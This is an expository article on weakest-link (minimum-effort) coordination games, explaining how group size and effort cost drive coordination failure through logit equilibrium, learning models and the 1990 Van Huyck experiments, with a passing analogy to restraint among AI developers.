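# Noisy choice and group size in weakest-link coordination: logit equilibrium, learning models and restraint among AI developers

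## The minimum-effort game and the effect of group size

In a minimum-effort game, or weakest-link game, several people each choose how much effort to make. The lowest effort anyone chooses determines the benefit everyone receives, and each person bears the cost of their own effort. Economists use the game as a simple model of team production, where one slow worker holds up the whole line, and of public goods that are only as good as their weakest part. In the 1980s, macroeconomists began using it to model slumps in which everyone does little because they expect everyone else to do little. An agreement among AI developers to hold back has the same structure if one developer can undo the benefit for all by breaking it.

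Group size matters a great deal in laboratory experiments, although in standard equilibrium theory it has no bearing on which common levels of effort are stable. The best-known evidence is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), where large groups fell to the lowest effort while many pairs rose to the highest. Two explanations of the difference start from the fact that people make errors and are unsure what others will do. Choices stay noisy permanently in the logit equilibrium of Simon Anderson, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, whereas in Vincent Crawford's learning models the uncertainty fades with experience but has already influenced where play settles.

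### From the stag hunt to the general game

The smallest version of the game has two effort levels and comes from a passage on hunting in Rousseau's 1755 discourse on inequality. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, adds payoffs to Rousseau's example. Each of n hunters independently chooses whether to hunt stag (effort 2) or rabbits (effort 1). The stag hunt succeeds only if every hunter joins it.

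| Hunter's own choice | All the others choose 2 | At least one other chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (stag) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 (rabbits) | 1 | 1 |

A hunter does best to join if all the others do, and to hunt rabbits if even one does not. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating alone. The game has two such equilibria in definite choices, one where all choose 2 and one where all choose 1, and everyone prefers the first. Crawford gives the example of a faculty meeting that cannot start until every member has arrived. All of them would like it to start on time, but waiting is tedious, so each wants to arrive just when the last of the others does. Everyone arriving on time is an equilibrium, and so is everyone arriving ten minutes late.

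With any number of effort levels, the payoff to player i is

min(e₁, …, eₙ) − c·eᵢ

where eᵢ is the player's own effort and c is the effort cost: the private cost of one unit of effort divided by the benefit of raising the group minimum by one unit. It lies between 0 and 1. The stag hunt is the case c = 1/2, with all the payoffs doubled.

Suppose now that everyone chooses the same effort e.

- A player who goes up by d leaves the minimum where it was and pays c·d more, a loss of c·d.
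- A player who goes down by d pulls the minimum down by d and saves c·d, a loss of (1 − c)·d.

Both losses are positive whenever c is between 0 and 1, so every common effort is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone is worse off. This holds for any number of players. At a common effort e each player earns (1 − c)·e, so all of them prefer a higher common effort to a lower one. The game therefore differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting from the outcome that is best for the group.

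There are also equilibria in which players randomise. Cartwright (2018), in *The Optimal Strategy in the Minimum Effort Game*, proves that a game with K effort levels has exactly K equilibria of the kind just described and K(K − 1)/2 mixed ones, so a game with seven levels has 7 and 21. In each mixed equilibrium, all the players randomise between the same two efforts, and each picks the higher one with probability c^(1/(n−1)). Oddly, a higher cost or a larger group therefore makes each player *more* likely to choose the higher effort. Players randomise only when they are indifferent between the two efforts. The higher effort earns more only if all n − 1 others choose it too, and indifference requires the probability of that to equal c exactly. In a larger group, each player has to choose the higher effort more often to keep that probability at c. The players still expect to earn no more than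 if they had settled on the lower effort for certain.

### Strategic uncertainty

When a game has several equilibria, game theorists usually add requirements, called refinements, until ideally only one is left. Trembling-hand perfection, a standard refinement, requires each player's choice to remain a best reply when the others make mistakes with some arbitrarily small probability. A strict equilibrium always passes, because if deviating lowers a player's payoff when the others make no mistakes, it still does so when their mistakes are rare enough. In the minimum-effort game, every common effort level is a strict equilibrium, so this refinement eliminates none of them. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, points out that they all survive properness and strategic stability as well. He argues that such refinements test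 only whether players who already expect a particular equilibrium would want to play their part in it. They don't help players who do not yet share an expectation.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory of equilibrium selection (1988) gives priority to payoff dominance, which means that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, rational players choose it. In this game, the rule selects the highest effort for any n and any c. It seems like good advice for a group, but it is less clear that one member should follow it, because high effort is wasted unless everyone else follows it too.

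Crawford calls the difficulty strategic uncertainty: uncertainty about what other players will do, even when the rules and payoffs are fully known. A little arithmetic shows how it grows with the group. Take a stag hunter who thinks that each of the others will choose the stag, independently, with probability q. The stag is then worth 2·q^(n−1) on average and rabbits are worth 1, so the stag is the better choice only if q^(n−1) is above 1/2. With one partner, q has to exceed 50%. With fourteen, it has to exceed 95%. (These are the mixed-equilibrium probabilities again, now as the confidence a player needs before high effort makes sense.)

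To estimate q, the hunter has to estimate what the others think. As Crawford describes it, a player has to believe that the case for high effort is so obvious that everyone else will probably think it is obvious to all. Most people seem to believe this of a small group and doubt it of a large one. People who expect large groups to fail choose low effort in them, which makes those groups fail. But neither the list of equilibria nor the usual refinements reflect this difference between small and large groups.

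### The 1990 experiment

Van Huyck and colleagues had undergraduates at Texas A&M University play the game for money. In each round, every subject in a group of 14 to 16 chose a whole-number effort from 1 to 7 and earned 0.2·min − 0.1·e + 0.6 dollars, where min is the lowest effort in the group and e is the subject's own. Each unit of effort cost 10 cents and each unit of the group minimum paid 20, so c was 1/2. The extra 60 cents kept payoffs from going negative.

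Each subject earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. A subject who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. Subjects could not communicate, and after each round they normally learned only the group minimum. In a few sessions the experimenters announced everyone's choices instead, which seems to have made little difference. The stakes were reasonable for students at the time. Crawford puts the range of possible earnings in a typical two-hour session at $5.74 to $35.30.

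Every session opened with this game in the full group. First-round choices were widely spread, then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of subjects had reached effort 1, which was the most common choice that round in every session.

Some of the groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing. In the first round 84% of subjects chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters restored the cost, effort fell again, faster than the first time, and within five rounds 84% of subjects chose 1. A few rounds of near-perfect coordination had evidently not persuaded them that they could rely on the others once effort was costly. The rounds without a cost also make it hard to attribute the collapse to confusion, since the same people found the best choice almost at once when it carried no risk.

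Some sessions had a last stage with the original payoffs, played in pairs (and, in one case, a group of three). Efforts varied with no clear trend when subjects met a new partner each round, but 90% of the subjects who kept the same partner reached effort 7 within seven rounds.

The result for fixed pairs contrasts most strikingly with the large groups, but it mixes the effect of group size with the effect of trying to influence a partner's later choices. Someone who will meet the same partner again can choose 7 now, at a loss, in the hope of drawing the partner up later. Crawford thinks this was the only treatment in which subjects tried much to influence each other's future choices. Elsewhere they seem to have used past play mainly to predict what others would do. Comparing large groups with re-matched pairs is therefore a fairer test of group size, though the evidence on re-matched pairs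 is thin. Crawford (1998), in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection*, counts nine large-group trials, all with a strong downward drift, and two trials with re-matched pairs, neither with any visible drift. The pairs also played last, after their members had already seen effort collapse once or twice. If that experience affected them, it probably lowered efforts in pairs, which would make the experiment understate the effect of group size.

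### Where the groups started

People in large groups did not start low, although one might expect them to see the danger and do so. Cartwright collected first-round choices from the 1990 experiment and from a later one, also with c = 1/2, that he ran with Joris Gillet and Mark van Vugt in groups of three and four. The last column of the table gives the effort he calculated to be best for a player who knew the distribution of choices in that row and expected each of the others to draw from it independently.

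| Players in group | Subjects | Chose 1 | Chose 2–4 | Chose 5–6 | Chose 7 | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1990) | 28 | 29% | 15% | 21% | 36% | 5 |
| 3 (later) | 36 | 3% | 55% | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| 4 (later) | 96 | 23% | 40% | 21% | 17% | 1 |
| 14 (1990) | 28 | 4% | 33% | 36% | 29% | 2 |
| 15 (1990) | 15 | 0% | 7% | 53% | 40% | 4 |
| 16 (1990) | 64 | 2% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 2 |

The rows differ, but not systematically with group size. Crawford describes the starting points in the 1990 treatments as roughly similar, though nearly three in ten of the subjects in pairs opened at effort 1, compared with about one in fifty in the large groups, probably because the pairs came after the large-group rounds. The large groups, if anything, began higher than the pairs and still ended far below the fixed pairs, so that difference arose during play.

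The quality of the opening choices did vary with group size. In the largest groups, hardly anyone chose the lowest effort, but one or two low choices among sixteen are enough to reduce everyone's payoff, so a well-informed player would have chosen 2. In pairs, a well-informed player would still have chosen 5, even though low choices were much more common. Subjects in the first round did not seem to take group size into account. Cartwright cites earlier work suggesting that people in larger groups start out as if they faced a single opponent.

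The opening choices also fit poorly with theories that select an equilibrium before play begins. Payoff dominance implies that everyone starts at 7, but in the 1990 data only 31% did so in large groups and 37% in re-matched pairs. Harsanyi and Selten's second criterion, risk dominance, favours roughly the equilibrium that is a best reply to the widest range of beliefs. If it takes priority instead, their theory selects effort 1 in the large groups, where only 2% of subjects began. That prediction is much closer to where the large groups ended up, but the theory describes players who reason their way to an equilibrium before the first move, whereas these players got there by watching one another.

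### What needs explaining

The experiment gives stronger evidence about group size than about effort cost. Making effort free changes the equilibria as well as the behaviour. At c = 0 a player loses nothing by raising their effort, so most common effort levels are no longer strict equilibria, and choosing 7 is at least as good as any other choice whatever the others do. Ordinary theory can therefore explain the result of that treatment on its own. Testing the effect of cost requires comparing values of c strictly between 0 and 1, where the strict equilibria are the same, and such tests came later. By 2024, teachers using Vecon Lab's *Minimum Effort Coordination Experiment* (2024), a classroom version of the game from the University of Virginia, could simply ask students to explain why coordination is harder with high effort costs and large numbers of players.

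The equilibria provide no such explanation. Increasing the group from two players to sixteen at c = 1/2 leaves the same seven common-effort equilibria, all strict and ranked in the same order from best to worst, and so does changing c to any other value between 0 and 1. The mixed equilibria shift towards higher effort when effort costs more or the group is larger, which is the opposite of what the large groups did.

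## How one player's errors change what the others should do

A common effort level is a strict equilibrium if any player who deviates from it alone does worse. In a group of sixteen, this test assumes that the other fifteen players make no mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) dropped this assumption in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In their theory, everyone makes errors, errors that lower a player's payoff more are rarer, and each player takes the others' errors into account. Group size then matters a great deal, even though the payoffs are unchanged.

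### Logit response

The idea that choice is partly random comes from psychology. When subjects compared the brightness of two lights or the loudness of two sounds, their answers followed the true difference, but with some randomness when it was small. As Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, economists replace brightness with expected payoff.

Logit response is the version they use most. A player who faces two options with expected payoffs π₁ and π₂ picks the first with probability

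exp(π₁/μ) / (exp(π₁/μ) + exp(π₂/μ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(π₁ − π₂)/μ))

The noise parameter μ sets how random the player's choice is. If the first option is better by 0.25, the player picks it 99% of the time when μ is 0.05, 78% when μ is 0.2, and 56% when μ is 1. As μ approaches 0 the player always takes the better option, and as μ grows the choice approaches a coin flip. Many papers write λ = 1/μ and call it precision.

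The formula depends only on the difference between the payoffs, so adding a fixed sum to both changes nothing. The 60 cents that Van Huyck and colleagues added to every payoff would have no effect on logit players. Multiplying the payoffs does affect their choices, and doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving μ.

"Error" here can include more than mistakes. The same formula results if we add a random disturbance with a particular bell-like distribution to each payoff and the player chooses the option with the larger total. The disturbance could be a slip, a misreading, or a private reason for the choice that an observer cannot see.

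### Equilibrium among people who err

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the probabilities with which the others actually make each choice, and those probabilities come from the others' own noisy responses. The equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that if players believe these probabilities, the response rule gives the same probabilities back. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that at least one such equilibrium always exists and that, as the noise vanishes, the logit version approaches Nash equilibria, though not necessarily all of them.

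In a logit equilibrium, mistakes can be common, and adjusting to them can greatly change everyone's choices. The trembling-hand test instead considers mistakes so rare that nobody needs to adjust to them.

Goeree and colleagues give two examples from experiments with changing partners, using the same noise level for both. In a prisoner's dilemma, where Nash equilibrium predicts no cooperation, subjects cooperated 20–25% of the time in the later rounds, close to the logit prediction. In the battle of the sexes, where each of two players wants the other to give way, subjects gave way 37% of the time, compared with 25% in the symmetric Nash equilibrium and about 40% in the logit equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues warn that a noise level that fits one experiment may not fit another.

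In the battle of the sexes, the more often one player gives way, the less reason the other has to do so, which keeps play near the middle. The minimum-effort game has the opposite feedback, because high effort becomes more attractive as the others' effort rises.

### The unequal cost of mistakes

A player who knew the others' efforts would match the lowest of them, whatever the effort cost c. Theories in which people make the best reply to what they have seen therefore imply the same behaviour at c = 1/4 as at c = 3/4. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, point out that c does affect the loss from a mistake, because a player loses c for each unit of effort above the others' lowest and 1 − c for each unit below it.

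Under logit response, the cheaper mistake is the more common one. With two effort levels one unit apart and μ = 0.2, a player who is certain of the others' choices errs this often:

| Effort cost c | Chooses high when all the others choose low | Chooses low when all the others choose high |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 22% | 2% |
| 1/2 | 8% | 8% |
| 3/4 | 2% | 22% |

Errors mostly raise effort when the effort cost c is low and reduce it when c is high. In the two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a player loses more by deviating, so low effort is risk dominant when c is above 1/2.

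These percentages are the same for a pair as for a group of sixteen. Group size matters because players who know that others err can't be certain that everyone else will choose high effort.

### Two effects of adding players

Suppose each player independently chooses high effort with probability p = 0.95. Both members of a pair do so 90% of the time, but all members of a group of sixteen do so only 44% of the time. The lowest of many draws tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, even if nobody behaves differently. This statistical effect cannot fully explain the 1990 results, because in the large groups individual efforts fell as well as the minimum.

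The second effect is strategic. As in the stag hunt, high effort pays off only if all n − 1 others supply it, so the expected value of one more unit, net of its cost, is

p^(n−1) − c

With p = 0.95 and c = 1/2, high effort is the better choice in groups of up to 14. If each player is reliable 99% of the time, it is the better choice in groups of up to 69. The condition is roughly that the number of other players times their error rate is below ln(1/c), which is 0.69 when c = 1/2. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore allows a group about five times as large.

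The 1990 experiment came close to this limit. Suppose a member of a group of sixteen, facing a cost of 10 cents a unit again, had expected each of the others to choose 7 independently with probability 0.96, as in the last round of free effort. Choosing 7 instead of 6 would have raised the minimum with probability 0.96¹⁵, or 54%. Each unit of the minimum was worth 20 cents, so the expected gain would have been 10.8 cents for a cost of 10, and slightly more doubt about the others would have made 6 a better choice than 7.

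Errors can help large groups in some games. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one person takes on a costly task. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, a larger group is more likely to have no volunteer. With noise, each person still volunteers some of the time, so in a large group somebody almost certainly will. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment in which the share of groups without a volunteer fell steadily as group size rose from 3 to 12. The effect of errors on a large group depends on whether one person is enough to complete the task or enough to spoil it.

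### When reliability itself falls

So far p has been a fixed number, but players who find high effort less worthwhile choose it less often, which makes it less worthwhile for the others in turn. Putting the value of high effort into the logit formula gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p^(n−1) − c)/μ))

Any p that satisfies this equation is a quantal response equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. The table gives all the solutions for c = 1/4 and μ = 0.2, where effort takes little from a player's payoff and choices are moderately noisy.

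| Group size n | Low solution | Middle solution | High solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 0.974 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.500 | 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.234 | 0.823 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 0.225 | – | – |

In a pair, both players choose high effort 95% of the time. If each player's probability of choosing high effort, p, stayed at 0.974 in a group of five, all five would choose it 88% of the time. This seven-point fall is the statistical effect of adding players. In the actual five-player equilibrium, all five choose high effort less than 0.1% of the time, so nearly all of the fall is strategic, meaning that it comes from players responding to the risk of one another's errors.

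Pairs do well because they can recover from low expectations. Suppose each partner is sure that the other will choose low. High effort then loses 0.25, a small enough loss that 22% choose it anyway. A player who expects 22% finds high effort only slightly worse than low, so 47% choose it. As expectations catch up, the share rises to 75%, then 92%, until p settles at 0.974. In a group of five, the same 22% error rate leaves only about one chance in 400 that all four others choose high, so nobody has a reason to raise their effort.

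In a group of five that starts with complete confidence, p falls slowly at first and then quickly. If everyone responds in each round to the previous round's probabilities, p falls from 1 to 0.91 over the first ten rounds and to 0.26 over the next seven. The decline starts slowly because high effort very nearly sustains itself. When players expect p to be 0.94, for example, they choose high effort with probability 0.934.

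Zhuang, Di and Wu (2014), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, use repeated responses like these to separate stable solutions from unstable ones. The middle solutions in the table are unstable and act as tipping points. A group of four climbs to the high solution if it starts with p above 0.823 and falls to the low one if it starts below that. A group of three that starts at p = 0.5 reaches the high solution.

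As the noise vanishes, these tipping points approach the mixed Nash equilibria, so those equilibria make more sense as thresholds of confidence than as forecasts of behaviour.

The number five depends on the values chosen for c and μ. With c = 1/2 and the same noise, the high solution is already gone at n = 3. With c = 1/4 and half the noise, μ = 0.1, it lasts up to n = 71, although each player must then err less than twice in a thousand choices. Because μ appears inside an exponential, a modest change in it changes the limit greatly. The model therefore supports much more confidence in the direction of the group-size effect than in the size at which a group will fail.

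Where high and low solutions coexist, the one a group reaches can depend on its history. If effort becomes free for a while in a group of four stuck at 0.234, effort rises, and it stays at the high solution of 0.960 when the cost returns. Romero (2011) studies this dependence on history in minimum-effort games and concludes that a temporary change may be able to move a group from a bad equilibrium to a good one. With five players and the same μ, there is no high solution, so effort falls back once the cost returns, as it did in the large groups in 1990.

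Theorists have also tried to choose between solutions without appealing to history. McKelvey and Palfrey start from extreme noise, where everyone flips a coin, and follow the solution as μ falls to 0. In this game the path leads to high effort if high effort is the better reply to a group of coin-flippers, which is true when (1/2)^(n−1) is greater than c. At c = 1/4, high effort is the better reply with two players, high and low effort are equally good with three, and low effort is better with four. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) is a recent example of work on such paths. But following the path is only one way to choose. As Yi (1999) notes in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, with a finite number of options every strict equilibrium is the limit of some logit equilibria, so where play begins is crucial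 when noise is low. This problem disappears when effort is continuous, since there is then only one logit equilibrium for each μ, as Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001) proved in *Minimum-effort coordination games*.

### What the calculation assumes

The term p^(n−1) is correct only if players err independently of one another. Suppose instead that a single cause, such as a confusing announcement, made everyone lapse at the same moments. The chance that all the others choose high effort would then be p in a group of any size, and with p = 0.95 high effort would pay in a group of a thousand. Real errors probably lie somewhere between these extremes, in which case the formula exaggerates the effect of adding players. (The logit formula also needs a player's disturbances to be independent and alike across the options. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response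 Equilibrium*, showed that the theory in its general form can fit any behaviour at all.)

The calculation also assumes that every player has the same μ, but a single erratic player can do a lot of harm in a weakest-link game. If one of the four players in the example has μ = 1 and the other three keep μ = 0.2, the high solution disappears, and the three steadier players choose high effort only about a quarter of the time.

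Unequal noise can also change which outcomes last. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2023), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, model a population in which each newcomer sees a random sample of other people's choices and makes the best reply to it. If all newcomers' samples are the same size, larger than one, the population almost always ends up making the same choice. If some newcomers see small samples and others see large ones, a mixture of choices can persist in which people often fail to coordinate. The result is mainly about pairs, but they extend it to larger groups and find similar behaviour in simulations with logit response. It suggests that the middle solutions in the table might sometimes be stable if players differed enough.

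The third assumption is that players know how often the others err. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1999), in *The Logit Equilibrium*, describe this as a form of rational expectations, in which people choose imperfectly but hold correct beliefs about how imperfectly everyone chooses. First-round behaviour in the laboratory contradicts this assumption, because players seemed to take no account of group size. A player who reasons as if facing a single opponent compares p with c and leaves out the exponent. With fifteen others, p = 0.8 and c = 1/2, high effort looks clearly worthwhile to such a player, although the chance that all fifteen choose high effort is under 4%.

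The assumption that players have correct beliefs is easier to defend when they have played for a while, and they can reach those beliefs without calculating anything. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (2004), Anderson, Goeree and Holt model players who adjust their effort gradually towards higher payoffs, with random error at each step. In the minimum-effort game with continuous effort, this process settles at the logit equilibrium from any starting point.

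## The logit equilibrium of Anderson, Goeree and Holt

With only two effort levels, a group of three or four could settle at high or low effort depending on where it started. If players can choose any effort between 0 and a maximum, however, each combination of group size, effort cost and noise has exactly one logit equilibrium. Anderson and colleagues proved this in their 2001 paper on the game, an early version of which was circulating by 1998. They also proved that larger groups and higher effort costs lead to lower effort.

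### The equilibrium condition

When effort is continuous, a player's noisy choice has a probability distribution over the whole range. Let F(e) be the probability that a player chooses effort e or less. The density f(e) is the slope of F, and it measures how concentrated the choices are around e. Under logit response, f(e) is proportional to exp(π(e)/μ), where π(e) is the expected payoff from effort e. Taking slopes, which a prime denotes, gives

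μf′(e) = π′(e)·f(e)

To find π′(e), consider a player who raises their effort slightly from e. Each extra unit costs c. It raises the group minimum only if all n − 1 other players have chosen more than e, which happens with probability (1 − F(e))^(n−1). The condition is therefore

μf′(e) = f(e)·[(1 − F(e))^(n−1) − c]

The expression in square brackets is the expected return on a little more effort. It is the same as p^(n−1) − c in the two-level game, except that p is now the probability of choosing more than e. The return is multiplied by f(e) because it determines the *proportional* change in the density. With a larger μ on the left, the same return produces a gentler slope. This is an equilibrium because the same F describes both the others' choices and the player's own response to them.

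The bracket falls steadily from 1 − c at effort 0, where everyone else is almost certain to choose more, to −c at the maximum, where nobody can choose more. The density therefore rises to a single peak, where the chance that all the others choose more is exactly c, and then declines. By Cartwright's rule for the best effort given a player's beliefs, this most common choice is also the best one for someone who knows the distribution, and errors spread out on both sides of it.

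In their 2004 model of gradual adjustment, Anderson and colleagues derived the same condition without assuming logit response. Players drift towards higher payoffs at a speed equal to π′(e), while random shocks push them up or down. On balance, the shocks move players from crowded effort levels to sparser ones. The distribution stops changing when the two movements cancel at every effort level, which gives μf′ = π′f, where μ is half the variance of the shocks. Players respond to the whole distribution of choices rather than to the latest choices of particular people, so the model suits experiments with changing partners better than it suits the large groups of 1990, whose members stayed together.

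### Comparing the two ends of the range

Because f is the slope of F, both sides of the condition are easy to integrate from 0 up to e:

μ[f(e) − f(0)] = [1 − (1 − F(e))^n]/n − cF(e)

Yi takes the same step in his analysis of related games. At the maximum effort F equals 1, which leaves

μ[f(max) − f(0)] = 1/n − c

The 1/n is the probability, averaged across a player's choices, that a little more effort raises the minimum, because n players who behave alike are each equally likely to make the lowest choice. If 1/n exceeds c, the density is higher at the top of the range than at the bottom.

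At c = 1/4, the right-hand side is 1/4 for a pair, zero for a group of four and −1/8 for a group of eight. Solving the full equation with a maximum effort of 1 and μ = 0.1 gives the following results.

| Group size n | Density at 0 | Density at maximum | Most common effort | Average effort | Average group minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.51 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
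| 8 | 1.49 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The distribution is asymmetric even though its density is equal at the two ends. In the group of four, the peak is well below the middle, with a long tail of higher efforts. In the group of eight, the average effort is more than five times the average minimum, so most of the effort is wasted. The average payoff in that group is about −0.02, slightly worse than if everyone chose 0.

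### Why there is only one equilibrium

A short argument for uniqueness, independent of the proof in the 2001 paper, starts by rearranging the integrated equation:

f = f(0) + {[1 − (1 − F)^n]/n − cF}/μ

Once f(0) is known, the density f at any effort depends only on F, the share of choices at or below that effort. Since f is the slope of F, a larger f(0) makes F steeper at every value it takes, so F reaches 1 at a lower effort. But F has to reach 1 exactly at the maximum effort, and only one value of f(0) makes it do so.

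For the pair in the table, if f(0) were 0.005, F would not reach 1 until effort 1.12, which is outside the range. If f(0) were 0.02, F would reach 1 too early, at effort 0.93. The right value is about 0.012. An equilibrium also always exists, because raising f(0) enough makes F reach 1 at an effort as close to 0 as we like, and lowering f(0) enough pushes that effort up without limit.

So far the argument has given all the players the same distribution. There is also no equilibrium in which some players tend to choose less than others. To see why, suppose Ann's density at 0 is higher than Bob's. Ann is then more likely than Bob to choose a low effort, so her effort is more likely to be the lower of the two, and a little extra effort gains more for her than for him. Her density therefore rises faster than his, or falls more slowly, and stays above it over the whole range. Her probabilities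 would then add up to more than his, which is impossible, since both must add up to 1. In a more general paper on the logit equilibrium, Anderson and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique and symmetric for a wider class of games in which payoffs depend on how players' choices rank.

Uniqueness depends on effort being continuous, as Yi noted. If players can choose only whole numbers, someone who slips from the common effort to the next one down loses 1 − c. When μ is small compared with that loss, such slips are rare enough for many different common efforts to persist. With continuous effort, a player can always choose slightly less and lose almost nothing, so small errors can gradually move a group away from any common effort. The continuous model is therefore a reasonable approximation to the seven-level experiment of 1990 only if the noise is not small compared with the payoff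 from a single step. It also cannot explain the lasting effects of history that Romero studied.

The form of the noise also affects whether it selects a single equilibrium. The logit formula can represent private reasons for a choice as well as mistakes, but a little private information does not by itself select between high and low effort. Asheim and Yoo (2007), in *Coordinating under incomplete information*, studied a minimum-effort game in which players have independent private types, and found that it still has a largest and a smallest equilibrium. If players differ slightly in their cost of effort, for example, each may still want to match whatever the others do. Logit disturbances instead attach separately to every possible effort, so even a player who expects everyone else to choose the maximum will sometimes choose something lower.

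### Larger groups and costlier effort

Raising n or c shifts the whole distribution of efforts down, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. This means that the chance of choosing a given effort or less rises at some effort levels and falls at none. The average and every percentile, including the median, are therefore no higher than before. Anderson and colleagues proved this for both n and c, and tracing F upwards shows why it holds.

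When n or c rises, the expression in curly brackets falls for every F above 0, and it falls more at higher F. If f(0) stayed the same, F would now rise too slowly to reach 1 by the maximum, so the new density has to start above the old one. The gap shrinks as F grows, and the new density must eventually drop below the old one, since otherwise F would reach 1 too early.

At low percentiles, the new density is higher than the old density at the same percentile, so each additional percentile covers a shorter range of effort, and the new distribution reaches the tenth percentile, say, at a lower effort than the old one. The gap in effort narrows only at higher percentiles, where the new density is lower, and closes only at the maximum effort, where both distributions reach 100%. Every percentile between 0 and 100 therefore lies at a lower effort than before. In the example with c = 1/4 and μ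 = 0.1, the median falls from 0.82 in a pair to 0.43 in a group of four and 0.27 in a group of eight.

Most of the fall in the group minimum comes from players responding to one another. In equilibrium, the lowest effort averages 0.69 in a pair and 0.06 in a group of eight. If eight people chose as members of a pair do, it would average 0.51.

The best choice for an individual changes in a similar way. A player facing seven others who behave like members of a pair would do best to choose 0.64 instead of 0.91. But the other seven have the same reason to lower their efforts, and once all eight have adjusted to one another, the best choice is 0.10. Anderson and colleagues call this a "snowball" effect, in which noise that causes only small individual deviations can greatly shift behaviour when each player's choice affects the others' payoffs.

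Anderson, Goeree and Holt use a market analogy to explain how logit equilibrium differs from Nash equilibrium. A shift in supply changes the price when the supply and demand curves both slope, but not when demand is perfectly elastic. Similarly, a change in effort cost in the minimum-effort game shifts all the noisy best replies but leaves the exact ones unchanged.

### The logistic curve for pairs

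For a pair, the equation has an exact solution. With n = 2 it becomes

f = f(0) + [(1 − c)F − F²/2]/μ

The slope of F is a quadratic function of F, so F follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that describes, for instance, a population that grows quickly at first and then levels off as it runs out of room. The full curve would run from below 0 to above 1, and F is only the part between 0 and 1. The density peaks where F is steepest, at F = 1 − c.

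At c = 1/4 and μ = 0.1, the full curve runs from just below 0 to about 1.5. F therefore follows roughly the lower two-thirds of the curve, which mostly gets steeper, so choices bunch towards the maximum. At c = 3/4, the full curve runs from about −0.5 to just above 1, and F follows roughly the upper two-thirds. The two distributions are mirror images, with average effort of 0.78 at c = 1/4 and 0.22 at c = 3/4.

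At c = 1/2 the distribution is symmetric around the middle of the range, so average effort is exactly half the maximum however much noise there is. The 1990 experiment used this cost and efforts from 1 to 7, so the theory predicts an average of 4. Yi compares this with the median effort of 5 among pairs who changed partners, and considers the two very close. The theory cannot explain the much higher efforts of pairs who stayed together, since it treats every round as a separate game. The comparison is also a weak test of the logit model in particular, because any theory with symmetric errors at c = 1/2 would predict an average in the middle.

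### The contrast with mixed equilibria

Effort cost has the opposite effect in the game's mixed Nash equilibria, where players randomise between two efforts. In a pair, the probability of the higher effort equals the effort cost c, so it rises from 25% to 75% when c rises from 1/4 to 3/4. Goeree and Holt report that the 2001 paper shows this opposite effect for continuous effort as well.

The same percentages appear in the logit equilibrium as the share of choices above the density's peak. The density peaks where the chance that all the others choose more is c, so in a pair 25% of choices are above the peak at c = 1/4 and 75% at c = 3/4. But the peak itself falls from 0.91 to 0.09. A higher cost moves the whole logit distribution down, whereas in a mixed equilibrium the two efforts stay fixed and only their probabilities can change to keep players indifferent between them.

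The same is true of group size. With c = 1/4, the probability of the higher effort in a mixed equilibrium rises from 25% in a pair to 82% in a group of eight. In the logit equilibrium, 82% of the choices in a group of eight lie above the peak, but only because the peak has fallen to 0.10.

### More and less noise

As μ grows, payoffs matter less and the distribution of effort approaches a uniform one. More noise therefore moves a group's average effort toward half the maximum, whether it would otherwise be higher or lower. The table shows average effort at c = 1/4, again with a maximum of 1. Only the ratio of μ to the maximum effort matters, so with a maximum of 10, the same pattern would appear at values of μ ten times as large.

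| Noise μ | Pair | Group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

As μ rises from 0.05 to 0.3, average effort in the group of eight more than doubles, but the average minimum rises only from under 0.04 to 0.09. This is because the extra noise mostly adds high efforts, which are wasted when one member chooses a low effort.

The effect of noise is not always so regular. When μ is large, average effort is approximately

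1/2 + [1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) − c/6]/(2μ)

so it is above half the maximum only if c is below 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)). That threshold is 1/2 for a pair, 1/15 for a group of eight and about 1/50 for a group of sixteen. As noise vanishes, the threshold for high effort is instead 1/n, a result that Anderson and colleagues obtained by showing that the equilibrium maximises a function called stochastic potential. For groups of three or more, 1/n is the easier threshold to meet. A group of eight with c = 0.1 would approach the maximum effort if its members made almost no errors, but at μ = 0.1 its average effort is only 0.48.

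## Why low effort wins once cost times group size exceeds one

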